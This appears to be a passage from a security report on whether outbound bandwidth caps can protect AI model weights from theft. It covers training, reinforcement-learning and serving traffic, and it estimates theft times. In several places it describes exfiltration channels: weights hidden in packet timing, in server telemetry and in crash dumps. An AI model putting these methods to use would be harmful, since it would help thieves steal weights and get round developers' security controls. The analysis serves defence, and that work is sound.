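Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied network caps for a different purpose, which was to let an outside inspector check that a developer is running models and not training new ones. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second when they trained language models across both, and about 10 kilobytes a second when they served a model to users. They concluded that a limit of one megabyte a second, or 8 Mbit/s, would keep a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. A thief could still copy a terabyte through that limit in under 12 days, so a cap on the links between copies of the model stops training well before it gives the weights much protection.

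### Why updates need the same protection as weights

Gradients and other updates can also reveal the weights. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and three updates change it by −0.02, +0.01 and −0.03. Anyone who knows the starting value and sees all three updates can calculate its final value, 0.46. The starting values of a new model often come from a random seed and the training code. According to the AWS documentation page *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, machines in a distributed training job usually send each other information directly related to the model, such as its weights.

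To rebuild a whole model from its gradients, a thief would have to collect all of them, which in the example come to 1.6 million terabytes over 90 days. Copying the finished weights once is much easier. But in reinforcement learning, where steps are fewer and updates much smaller, collecting the updates becomes a realistic way to steal the model.

### Fresh weights for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows the main training run, the model attempts tasks, a stage called rollout, and the training software makes successful behaviour more likely. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo-DCR* that rollout takes more than 70 percent of the running time and suits different hardware from training, so developers often run the two on separate clusters. Both clusters hold the full weights, and the training cluster has to send the rollout cluster a new version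 after every step.

This transfer can take only seconds inside a data centre. The system in *fabric-lib* (2025) sends a trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 rollout chips in 1.3 seconds, whereas existing software can take tens to hundreds of seconds. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports 15 to 18 seconds to update six groups of machines with about 260 GB of weights from a smaller model. Some early systems passed the weights through shared file systems, which took tens of minutes, according to *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on training a trillion-parameter model.

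Transfers over long distances are slower. Jiang and colleagues measured 87.5 minutes for a full trillion-parameter checkpoint between two regions of Amazon's cloud. They cite a rollout time of 12,202 seconds for Kimi K2, an open trillion-parameter model. Rollout was 87 percent of a step, so a whole step took about 3.9 hours. If each step also had to wait 44 hours for new weights to pass through a 100 Mbit/s cap, the machines would be idle 92 percent of the time.

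Most of those bytes are redundant. The usual 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so neighbouring values near 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. Reinforcement learning typically changes a parameter by around a millionth per update, and rounding usually removes a change that small. Jiang and colleagues found that only about 1 to 2 percent of the stored values change in a step, and they send only those changes, in a form that reproduces the new weights exactly. In a deliberately hard test where 3 percent of the values changed, the updates for a 120-billion-parameter model were 2.4 percent of its size. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates up to about 100 times smaller than the full weights.

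At 2.4 percent, an update for the example model is 48 GB and takes 64 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. Machines that waited for it would be idle 21 percent of the time. They could avoid most of the delay by using the old weights until the new ones arrived. Spreading each update over the whole 3.9-hour step would require only 27 Mbit/s.

This training traffic comes closest to fitting under a cap, but a cap of 27 Mbit/s is still too high to protect the weights. At that rate, a thief could copy the full terabyte in 3.4 days, or a version compressed to 100 GB in about eight hours. Under a strict cap of 12.7 kbit/s, a single 48 GB update would take nearly a year.

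A thief who already has an earlier version of the model needs to steal even less data. If the developer started from a published model, the thief can download that model and steal only the difference between its weights and the finished ones, which may be much smaller than the finished weights themselves. That developer should set its cap based on the size of the difference.

The way the updates travel also matters, because every copy counts against the cap. When Jiang and colleagues sent updates through cloud storage, each rollout server downloaded its own copy, so eight servers used eight times the bandwidth. They also tested a relay, in which only one copy crosses the boundary to a single server, which passes it on to the others over local links.

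The rollout machines have to be inside the boundary, and developers often use the same machines to serve customers. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one software system that handles both customer requests and rollout, and sends new weights directly from the training chips to every serving chip. In *ModelLess* (2026), a newly started serving program can copy the weights from one that is already running. Both designs save time by making the weights easy to copy between machines. To use a tight cap, a developer would have to reserve separate machines for rollout and give up the savings from using idle serving capacity.

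### Checkpoints

A full checkpoint holds the weights and the state of the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so the checkpoint stores three numbers per parameter. At four bytes each, that is 12 TB for a trillion parameters. A thief could continue the training run from a full checkpoint, which makes it more useful to them than the weights alone.

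Developers need frequent checkpoints because chips fail often in large runs. The Google paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses a deliberately harsh assumption of one interruption per chip per year. At that rate, one of the 39,000 chips in the example would fail about every 14 minutes. Saving a 12 TB checkpoint within a minute takes 1.6 Tbit/s, about the same bandwidth as the gradients need. At 100 Mbit/s, roughly 1,200 chips would fail before the first checkpoint finished.

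Some systems save checkpoints even more often. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes one that does so after every reinforcement-learning step. Each step takes minutes, and moving the checkpoint from memory to disk takes about ten seconds.

A developer can avoid this problem by storing checkpoints inside the boundary, but a fire or flood could then destroy everything. An off-site backup could travel on encrypted drives, but under RAND's limit of a hundredth of the weights per device, a 12 TB checkpoint would need 600 drives. A developer might carry out only the weights and accept a rough restart without the optimizer's averages.

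### Copies for serving sites

After training, the developer has to send the weights to the sites that serve customers, including any cloud partners. At 8 bits per parameter and 100 Mbit/s, one copy takes 22 hours, and copies for ten sites, sent one after another, take about nine days. A developer could accept this delay because it releases a major model only every few months.

A cap tight enough to delay a thief for months would delay the model's release for as long. A one-way link into the serving site would speed up delivery of the weights, but it would also give a thief a fast way to get them out of the training site.

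Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw a small version of this conflict in their tests. Text, image and video generation all stayed below their limit of one megabyte a second, but loading the model onto the chips beforehand exceeded it. A developer could lift the cap briefly for each delivery, but an intruder could wait for that moment. Carrying an encrypted drive to each site is slower to organise but leaves the cap in place.

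### Training with less communication

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to train one model at distant sites. Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone for a set number of steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and start again from the result. Synchronising every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic a hundredfold.

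Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, divides the model into 24 parts and synchronises one at each step, so the traffic is steady. A central program combines the changes from whichever sites are ready, and a failure at one site doesn't stop the others. The program sends each site new parameter values, so 24 consecutive messages together contain the whole model.

The table gives the bandwidth that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calculates for training a model with 5 billion parameters across eight sites. At these speeds, the chips would spend 95 percent of their time computing.

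| Method | Steps of 1 second | Steps of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synchronisation, 16 bits per value | 198 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.84 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

The company's summary of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 198 Gbit/s with 0.84 Gbit/s, a 236-fold saving in bandwidth. Sending numbers with fewer bits accounts for about a factor of four, and the method itself for about a factor of 60.

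The loss of quality in these tests was small on average. Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 for ordinary training. The gaps were larger on individual tests. Of two 5-billion-parameter models trained on 72 billion tokens, the one trained the ordinary way scored 2.1 points higher on image tasks. In larger runs, after further training, the DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinary model on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

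There is also a limit to how far developers can compress the updates. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by only 0.09 percent. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32 percent, and at 1 bit by 83 percent.

The quality comparisons cover models with up to 9 billion parameters, more than a hundred times smaller than the example. The Google team found that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models and training text grow, which suggests that it might work at a trillion parameters, but nobody has published such a test. An earlier study, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), pointed out that most research had compared only how well the models predict text, not how they perform on tasks after fine-tuning. According to the Google paper, DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training in that study's own experiments.

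Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation. The paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because the team had not arranged the extra bandwidth that a conventional run would have had. A thief could copy the 24 GB of weights over a 2 Gbit/s link in about a minute and a half.

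*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) considers link speeds closer to those a cap would allow. Its method has sites exchange updates with one another in a way that lets more of the communication overlap with computing. In a simulation with eight groups of machines and 200 Mbit/s links, training on a trillion tokens took about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. But the paper's experiments used models of up to about a billion parameters. The weights of a billion-parameter model take up 2 GB and would cross the same link in 80 seconds.

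### Why the saving does not protect the weights

Larger models need faster links, but they also take longer to steal, so the two effects cancel out. Suppose the sites send b bits per parameter at each synchronisation and synchronise every T seconds. If the link is just fast enough, then

link rate = parameters × b ÷ T

A thief whose copy has c bits per parameter and who uses the whole link needs

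theft time = parameters × c ÷ link rate = T × c ÷ b

The number of parameters cancels out, so the theft time depends only on how often the sites synchronise and how many bits per parameter they send compared with the thief. The table uses ten-second steps for the main training run and Kimi K2's 3.9-hour steps for reinforcement learning. The last column assumes the thief has compressed the weights to 0.8 bits per parameter, in line with RAND's safety factor of ten.

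| Traffic | Bits per parameter | Time between synchronisations | Theft at 8 bits | Theft at 0.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 16 | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, every 24 steps | 4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 seconds |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 4 | 83 minutes | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates, changes only | 0.38 | 3.9 hours | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
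| DiLoCo, once a day | 4 | 24 hours | 2 days | 4.8 hours |

If a cap were low enough that stealing a compressed copy took two years, the sites could exchange 4-bit updates only once every ten years. DiLoCo makes distant sites much easier to connect, but training across them still needs far more outbound data than a protective cap would allow.

In a test on real machines, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo. Synchronising every 500 steps reduced the traffic between their two servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Even that would take 28 hours to send through their limit of one megabyte per second. The example model has 125 times as many parameters as theirs.

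### Keeping the traffic inside the boundary

A protective cap cannot carry training traffic, so the developer has to keep all of that traffic inside the cap. The simplest way is to put the whole run in one building. If each of the 39,000 chips uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 54 megawatts. A run with ten times as much computing needs 540 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. A mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters needs far less power, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

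A developer that can't get enough electricity at one site could connect two sites with an encrypted link and put both inside one boundary. The cap then applies only to traffic leaving the pair. An intruder at one site could send the weights to the other but would still face the cap when sending them out from there. Someone who taps the cable would get only encrypted data.

Decoupled DiLoCo would need roughly 8 to 17 Gbit/s between the two sites, compared with about 2 Tbit/s for ordinary synchronisation. The 8 Gbit/s figure comes from scaling up Google's simulation for a 5-billion-parameter model, and the 17 Gbit/s figure comes from the formula above. A site that had dropped out for a long time would have to fetch the full 12 TB state before rejoining, which would take about an hour and a half at 17 Gbit/s.

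The encryption equipment then becomes as important as the cap. If intruders get its keys or take over the devices, they have a fast way to get data out, so Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about long-distance links apply here too. An intruder inside could also leak data to an accomplice monitoring the cable by changing the timing of the encrypted packets. At 17 Gbit/s, the link carries about 1.4 million packets of 1,500 bytes each second. If each packet's timing carried one bit, a 100 GB copy would leave in about a week. Sending packets at a constant rate, with dummy data to fill the gaps, would close this channel. IOWN Global Forum's *Security PoC Report* (2026), from a telecoms industry group, describes a trial meant to verify that end-to-end data protection is feasible for AI training at distant sites over all-optical networks.

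The third way is to carry updates between the sites on encrypted drives. A 4-bit update for the example model is 500 GB, so it fits on one drive. Suppose copying, travelling and loading take six hours, and the sites exchange drives once a day. If both sites stop during the exchange, the machines are idle 25 percent of the time. If they keep training, each update is six hours, or about 2,160 steps, out of date when it arrives.

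The table compares the options for the 90-day run.

| Arrangement | Idle time caused by the arrangement | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips at one site | None | 90 days |
| Only half the chips, at one site | The other half is free for different work | 180 days |
| Two sites, encrypted link, ordinary synchronisation at 2 Tbit/s | About 10% | 100 days |
| Two sites, encrypted link, Decoupled DiLoCo at 8 to 17 Gbit/s | About 1 to 10% | 91 to 100 days |
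| Two sites, daily drives, machines wait | 25% | 120 days |
| Two sites, daily drives, machines keep training | None | 90 days, with unknown loss of quality |
| Two sites, 100 Mbit/s cap, DiLoCo every 500 steps, machines wait | 89% | 2.2 years |
| Two sites, 100 Mbit/s cap, ordinary synchronisation | 99.99% | Nearly 4,000 years |

If a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving all 39,000 idle for a day costs about $1.9 million. Waiting for the drives would add about $56 million to the run, and a 10 percent loss over an encrypted link would add about $19 million. The link also costs money to build and protect, but a developer that can secure it would probably prefer it to drives for the main training run.

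Drives may suit reinforcement learning better than ordinary training. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, sites that each run their own reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. At ten seconds a step, a day of ordinary training contains 8,640 steps, far more than the 24 between synchronisations in Google's tests. At Kimi K2's pace, a day of reinforcement learning contains about six steps, well within that interval. However, Google's tests synchronised sites during the main training run, not during reinforcement learning.

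## A text service behind a cap: responses, protocol overhead and logs

Unlike a training run, a text service has to send little more than its answers out of the building. DeepSeek published figures for a full day of its traffic in early 2025, so the calculations here can start from a real service. DeepSeek has no reason to cap its outbound data, because it gives away the weights of the two models it was serving, V3 and R1. The same calculations would apply to a developer with secret weights and similar traffic.

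### One day of DeepSeek's traffic

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. DeepSeek's website, app and API together received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. The service ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs.

These figures agree with one another. DeepSeek uses separate servers for reading prompts (prefill) and writing answers (decode). Its *open infra index* gives 73,700 input tokens a second for a prefill server and 14,800 output tokens a second for a decode server. At those speeds, the day's traffic needs 95.5 prefill servers and 131.4 decode servers, or 226.9 in all, almost exactly the reported average.

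The output is 1.94 million tokens a second. V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, the figure *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) uses for a model of the same family, one copy takes up 671 GB.

| Form of the output | Per day | Average rate | Compared with one copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 4 bytes per token | 672 GB | 62 Mbit/s | 100% |
| Token numbers, 2 bytes per token | 336 GB | 31 Mbit/s | 50% |
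| Compressed to 1.5 bits per token | 31.5 GB | 2.9 Mbit/s | 5% |

As ordinary text, one day's answers take up as much space as the model that wrote them.

Traffic has since grown faster than models. According to research by the consultancy Exponential View, reported in Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026), output tokens grew 30-fold between January 2025 and April 2026. DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (Shan, Quilici and Chen, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026), only 2.4 times as many as V3. If DeepSeek's output had grown as fast as the market, DeepSeek would now generate 5 trillion tokens a day, or 20 terabytes of text. That is as much data as more than twelve copies of V4 at 8 bits per parameter.

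### How little of the network the text uses

A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends about 170 kbit/s if each token number takes 17 bits. DeepSeek's decode servers write about 15,000 tokens a second, which takes 250 kbit/s as token numbers or 470 kbit/s as ordinary text. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek connects its servers at 400 Gbit/s, so the text uses about a millionth of the connection's capacity.

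Faster software makes little difference. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second from a server with eight H100 chips, or about 710 kbit/s of text. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, reports 2,200 tokens a second for each newer H200 chip, or about 560 kbit/s for eight.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the chips available at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. Even 20 billion tokens a second is 640 Gbit/s of ordinary text, which two of DeepSeek's server connections could carry. A cap large enough for the responses therefore doesn't slow the GPUs.

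### When the packaging outweighs the text

Most chat services send each token as soon as the model generates it, so the reader can watch the answer appear. A common format puts every token in its own message, with labelled fields that identify the answer, the model and the time. Each message also needs the usual network headers. The 250 bytes in the table is an estimate that depends on the length of the names, but internet standards largely fix the sizes listed below it.

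| Part of the message | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Text of the token | 4 |
| Labelled fields around the text | 250 |
| Web protocol (HTTP/2) frame | 9 |
| Encryption (TLS) | 22 |
| TCP and IP headers | 52 |
| Ethernet framing | 38 |
| Total | 375 |

The packaging is 93 times the size of the text. In this format, one day of DeepSeek's answers would total 63 terabytes, or 5.8 Gbit/s. A thief using all of that bandwidth could copy the 671 GB model in 15 minutes, compared with a day if the cap allowed only enough bandwidth for the bare text.

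In Greenblatt's design, customers' connections end at the outer site, so the outer site can add all this packaging after the text has crossed the cap. The link between the sites still needs 90 bytes of TCP, IP and Ethernet headers for each packet, which is wasteful if the packet carries only one two-byte token number. The inner site can reduce the overhead per token by putting many tokens in one packet.

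DeepSeek's customers each received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 answers were in progress at any moment. The table assumes a three-byte label identifying the answer each group of tokens belongs to, and two spare bits for each compressed group.

| What one packet carries | Bits per token | Average rate | Extra wait at the start of an answer | Time to copy 671 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
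| One token in the public format | 3,000 | 5.8 Gbit/s | None | 15 minutes |
| One token number | 760 | 1.5 Gbit/s | None | 1 hour |
| One token number from each of 289 answers | 42 | 83 Mbit/s | 0.02 seconds | 18 hours |
| Ten token numbers from each of 62 answers | 20 | 38 Mbit/s | 0.4 seconds | 39 hours |
| Ten compressed tokens from each of many answers | 4.4 | 8.5 Mbit/s | 0.4 seconds | 7 days |
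| Fifty compressed tokens from each of many answers | 2.1 | 4.2 Mbit/s | 2.3 seconds | 15 days |

Combining many customers' tokens adds almost no delay, because a decode server writes enough to fill a packet in about 20 milliseconds. Waiting for more tokens from the same answer does delay the reader, but the outer site can hide most of that delay by releasing each burst at a steady 21 tokens a second, so the reader waits once, at the start. When software calls the model, it often needs the complete answer before it can do anything, and in those cases the inner site could compress the whole answer as one message.

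Once the text is compressed, the label is the largest item, taking 24 bits while its ten tokens take about 15. The two sites could drop the labels by keeping the active answers in an agreed order, so that a token's place in the packet identifies its answer. But if the two lists ever differed, customers would receive pieces of one another's answers, so I expect most operators to keep the labels and use longer bursts.

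Incoming prompts also use some of the outbound cap, because under the ordinary internet protocol a receiver acknowledges roughly every second packet. DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens a day are about 2.4 terabytes of text, and acknowledging them would use 7 Mbit/s, more than the compressed answers would. A one-way inbound link, like those that suit the SL5 Standard's enclaves, sends no acknowledgements.

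### Spare capacity for the busy hours

DeepSeek's load is high by day and low at night, when it moves some servers to research and training. It used 23 percent more servers at peak than on average, and its traffic may have varied more than that if its servers were less busy at night. By September 2026 it was charging more for its API at peak times, according to the prices in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026).

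Suppose demand is twice the average for eight hours a day and half the average for the other sixteen. The table shows what happens to DeepSeek's output, sent as ordinary text, if the service refuses whatever doesn't fit under the cap.

| Cap | Share of the answers that get through | Unused capacity per day |
|---|---|---|
| 62 Mbit/s, the average rate | 67% | 224 GB |
| 93 Mbit/s | 83% | 448 GB |
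| 124 Mbit/s, the peak rate | 100% | 672 GB |

If the service queued the answers instead, a cap set at the average rate would leave a backlog of 224 GB at the end of the busy period. The last customers in the queue would wait eight hours, and the backlog would clear just as the next busy period began. That delay would be acceptable for overnight jobs but not for a chatbot.

Refusing a third of the answers would be expensive. DeepSeek calculated that the day's tokens would have earned $562,027 if all were billed at R1's price, although its real revenue was much lower. A third of that is about $187,000, while renting the GPUs for the day would cost $87,072. An operator would therefore almost certainly set the cap at peak traffic. A thief could then send out 672 GB a day during quiet hours, enough for a full copy of the weights, without delaying any answers.

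The operator can close most of this gap by adding a daily budget to the rate cap. If the budget is 10 percent above an average day's traffic, the thief can send only 67 GB a day and needs ten days to copy the model. Network engineers often enforce both limits with a "token bucket", in which tokens are permissions to send data, not pieces of text. Tokens build up at a fixed rate until the bucket is full, and each byte sent uses some up. In this example the bucket has to hold 224 GB to get through the busy period. A thief who blocked every customer when the bucket was full could send 448 GB in eight hours, two-thirds of the model, unless someone cut the link.

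A timetable would be simpler to enforce in hardware. The operator could lay four 31 Mbit/s cables and unplug three every night. The operator could instead fill the quiet hours with dummy data, but the dummy data would have to come from a device an intruder can't reach, because a compromised server could send weights in its place.

Random variation requires much less spare capacity than the daily cycle. If customers' requests are independent, the number of answers in progress at a service of DeepSeek's size should rarely differ from its expected value by more than 1 percent. If the same traffic were spread over 100 sites, each site would have about 930 answers in progress and need 10 percent spare capacity. Splitting a service limits what a thief can take from one site, but the combined cap has to be higher.

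### Traffic between servers that share a request

The cap has to go around the whole service, because the servers exchange far more data with each other than they send to customers. After a prefill server reads a prompt, it sends its working memory, called the KV cache, to a decode server. *Think Before You Grid-Search* gives 70 KB of cache per token for a model of V3's design, about 17,500 times the size of the token's text. DeepSeek's 608 billion daily input tokens would therefore produce 43 petabytes of cache a day, or 3.9 Tbit/s. At that rate, a thief could copy the model in under two seconds.

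The storage system also has to be inside the cap. DeepSeek saves the cache on disk in case another request begins with the same text, and 56 percent of the day's input tokens came from that cache. Its storage system can deliver more than 40 GB a second to one server, fast enough to move the whole model in about 16 seconds.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek spreads the experts for decoding over 144 GPUs in 18 servers. Each token goes through eight experts in each of 58 layers. V3 represents a token with 7,168 numbers, which go to each expert at one byte each and come back at two, so one token of output causes about 10 MB of traffic between GPUs. A cap would therefore have to surround at least 18 decode servers. Prefill groups have four servers. At the average load, DeepSeek would have run about seven decode groups and 24 prefill groups, each with at least one full copy of the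 weights.

Keeping this traffic inside doesn't slow the servers, but it makes them less flexible. DeepSeek could lend idle servers to researchers at night because it had no boundary to keep. A developer with a boundary would have to bring the research inside it or erase the weights from each server before lending it out. If the developer did neither, and its usage matched DeepSeek's, an average of 51 servers would sit idle, the difference between peak and average use. At $2 an hour for each GPU, they would cost about $19,700 a day, adding 23 percent to the cost of the GPUs in use.

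### Logs, measurements and crash dumps

The data that engineers want to see can easily exceed the answers in volume, even though the answers compress to 31.5 GB a day. The table is based on four hidden tokens for every visible one, an average answer of 500 tokens with a one-kilobyte log entry, and 1,000 readings every ten seconds from each of the 278 servers.

| Data | Size | What can stay inside | What people outside need |
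|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' prompts, as token numbers | 1.2 TB a day | Working copies | The outer site already has them |
| Hidden reasoning, as token numbers | 1.3 TB a day | All of it except flagged passages | Passages that a monitoring system flags |
| Log entries for each request | 336 GB a day | The full log | Counts of each kind of error |
| Readings such as temperature, memory use and queue length | 38 GB a day | The detailed readings | Whether each server is healthy |
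| Crash dump from one server | Up to 640 GB of GPU memory | The dump | A short error report |

The outer site can store prompts without sending anything across the cap, because they arrive through it. Hidden reasoning has to stay inside, along with anything that reads it. That includes the verification server that recomputes answers, because the model's choice of each visible word depends on the hidden text before it.

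Raw measurements from the servers would take up 3.6 Mbit/s, more than the compressed answers, and the operator can't recompute a chip's past temperature to check the reported figure. An intruder could therefore replace the last digits of each reading with stolen data. If half the bits carried weights, the intruder would have a full copy in 35 days, however well the operator checked the answers. Sending a two-bit health code for each server every minute instead would take about 9 bit/s in total and leave almost no room for stolen data.

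A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed. Ordinary dumps cover the server's main memory, which may still hold weights from when the program loaded them, and debugging tools can add the GPU's memory. Each GPU in a DeepSeek prefill server holds nine expert slots per layer, so one server holds 72 of the 288 slots in its four-server group, or a quarter. RAND warned that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might already provide dangerous capabilities. Dumps from all four servers would contain the whole model.

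Many systems automatically send crash dumps to a central error service, and an operator would have to switch that off. The operator could instead analyse each dump behind the cap and send out only the error message and the list of functions that were running, which takes a few kilobytes.

### Fixing faults from outside

Under these rules, engineers outside see that something failed and roughly where, but not the data that caused it. They can often reproduce a fault on an unprotected cluster by running the same program with random weights of the same shape. This should work for most problems with memory, timing or networking, but not for a fault that depends on the values of the weights, such as a calculation that overflows on certain prompts. Someone would have to go inside to investigate that kind of fault. A chip maker's engineers would also have to go inside if they needed a full dump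 to diagnose a hardware fault.

Security staff have a similar problem during an intrusion. Investigators usually copy whole disks and complete logs to their own machines. Under a cap of 4.2 Mbit/s, one 640 GB dump would take about two weeks even if the service sent no answers at all. Twenty investigators using text terminals at 10 kbit/s each would use about 5 percent of the cap, while a single screen shared as video at 2 Mbit/s would use about half. Lifting the cap for emergencies would be risky, because an intruder could cause a fault to get it lifted. It would be safer to keep a separate copy of the logs in a room inside the boundary that investigators can reach quickly at any hour.

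Cutting the outbound link in response to a suspected theft would also cut off the alerts that outside staff rely on. A separate line at 9,600 bits per second could stay connected. It carries about ten lines of log text a second, and copying the model through it would take almost 18 years.

### Extra GPUs for compression and checking

Compression and verification also need GPUs. At the speed Adams and colleagues measured, compressing a day of DeepSeek's output would occupy about 44 older A100 chips at each site. Together, the 88 chips equal about 5 percent of the service's GPU count, although decompression could need many more.

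Verification takes little compute because it covers only a small sample, but it still requires holding the whole model in memory. An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so V3 needs at least nine of them, which in practice means two servers, or about 1 percent of the GPUs in use. A small service would need the same two servers but have much less revenue to pay for them.

### Theft times for the DeepSeek example

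The last table assumes that the outer site adds all the packaging and that a daily budget matches the average traffic. Without the daily budget, a cap at twice the average rate would halve the times in the first two rows. Compressed answers travel in bursts of fifty tokens. With verification, the thief hides only 0.08 bits in each token, as in the test behind the 0.5 percent figure.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can step in, thefts that take days or weeks and leave time to respond, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. With only a cap, a theft is close to the first kind, and well within it if the thief compresses the weights first. Compressing the answers gives the operator days to respond, and only verification makes the theft of a full copy take more than a year.

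The verification row is the least certain. Its tests used models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the noisiest models in the later tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues were mixtures of experts, like V3. The row also applies only to a thief who wants to avoid the alarm. A thief who ignores it can take 45 GB a day until someone cuts the link. The last column uses the traffic and model size estimated earlier for 2026.

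| Defences | Most the thief can take per day | Full copy, 671 GB | Copy shrunk tenfold, 67 GB | Full copy of a 1.6 TB model with 30 times the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only, answers as ordinary text | 672 GB | 1 day | 2.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Cap lowered to fit compressed answers | 45 GB | 15 days | 36 hours | 28 hours |
| Compressed answers and verification | 1.7 GB | 400 days | 40 days | 32 days |
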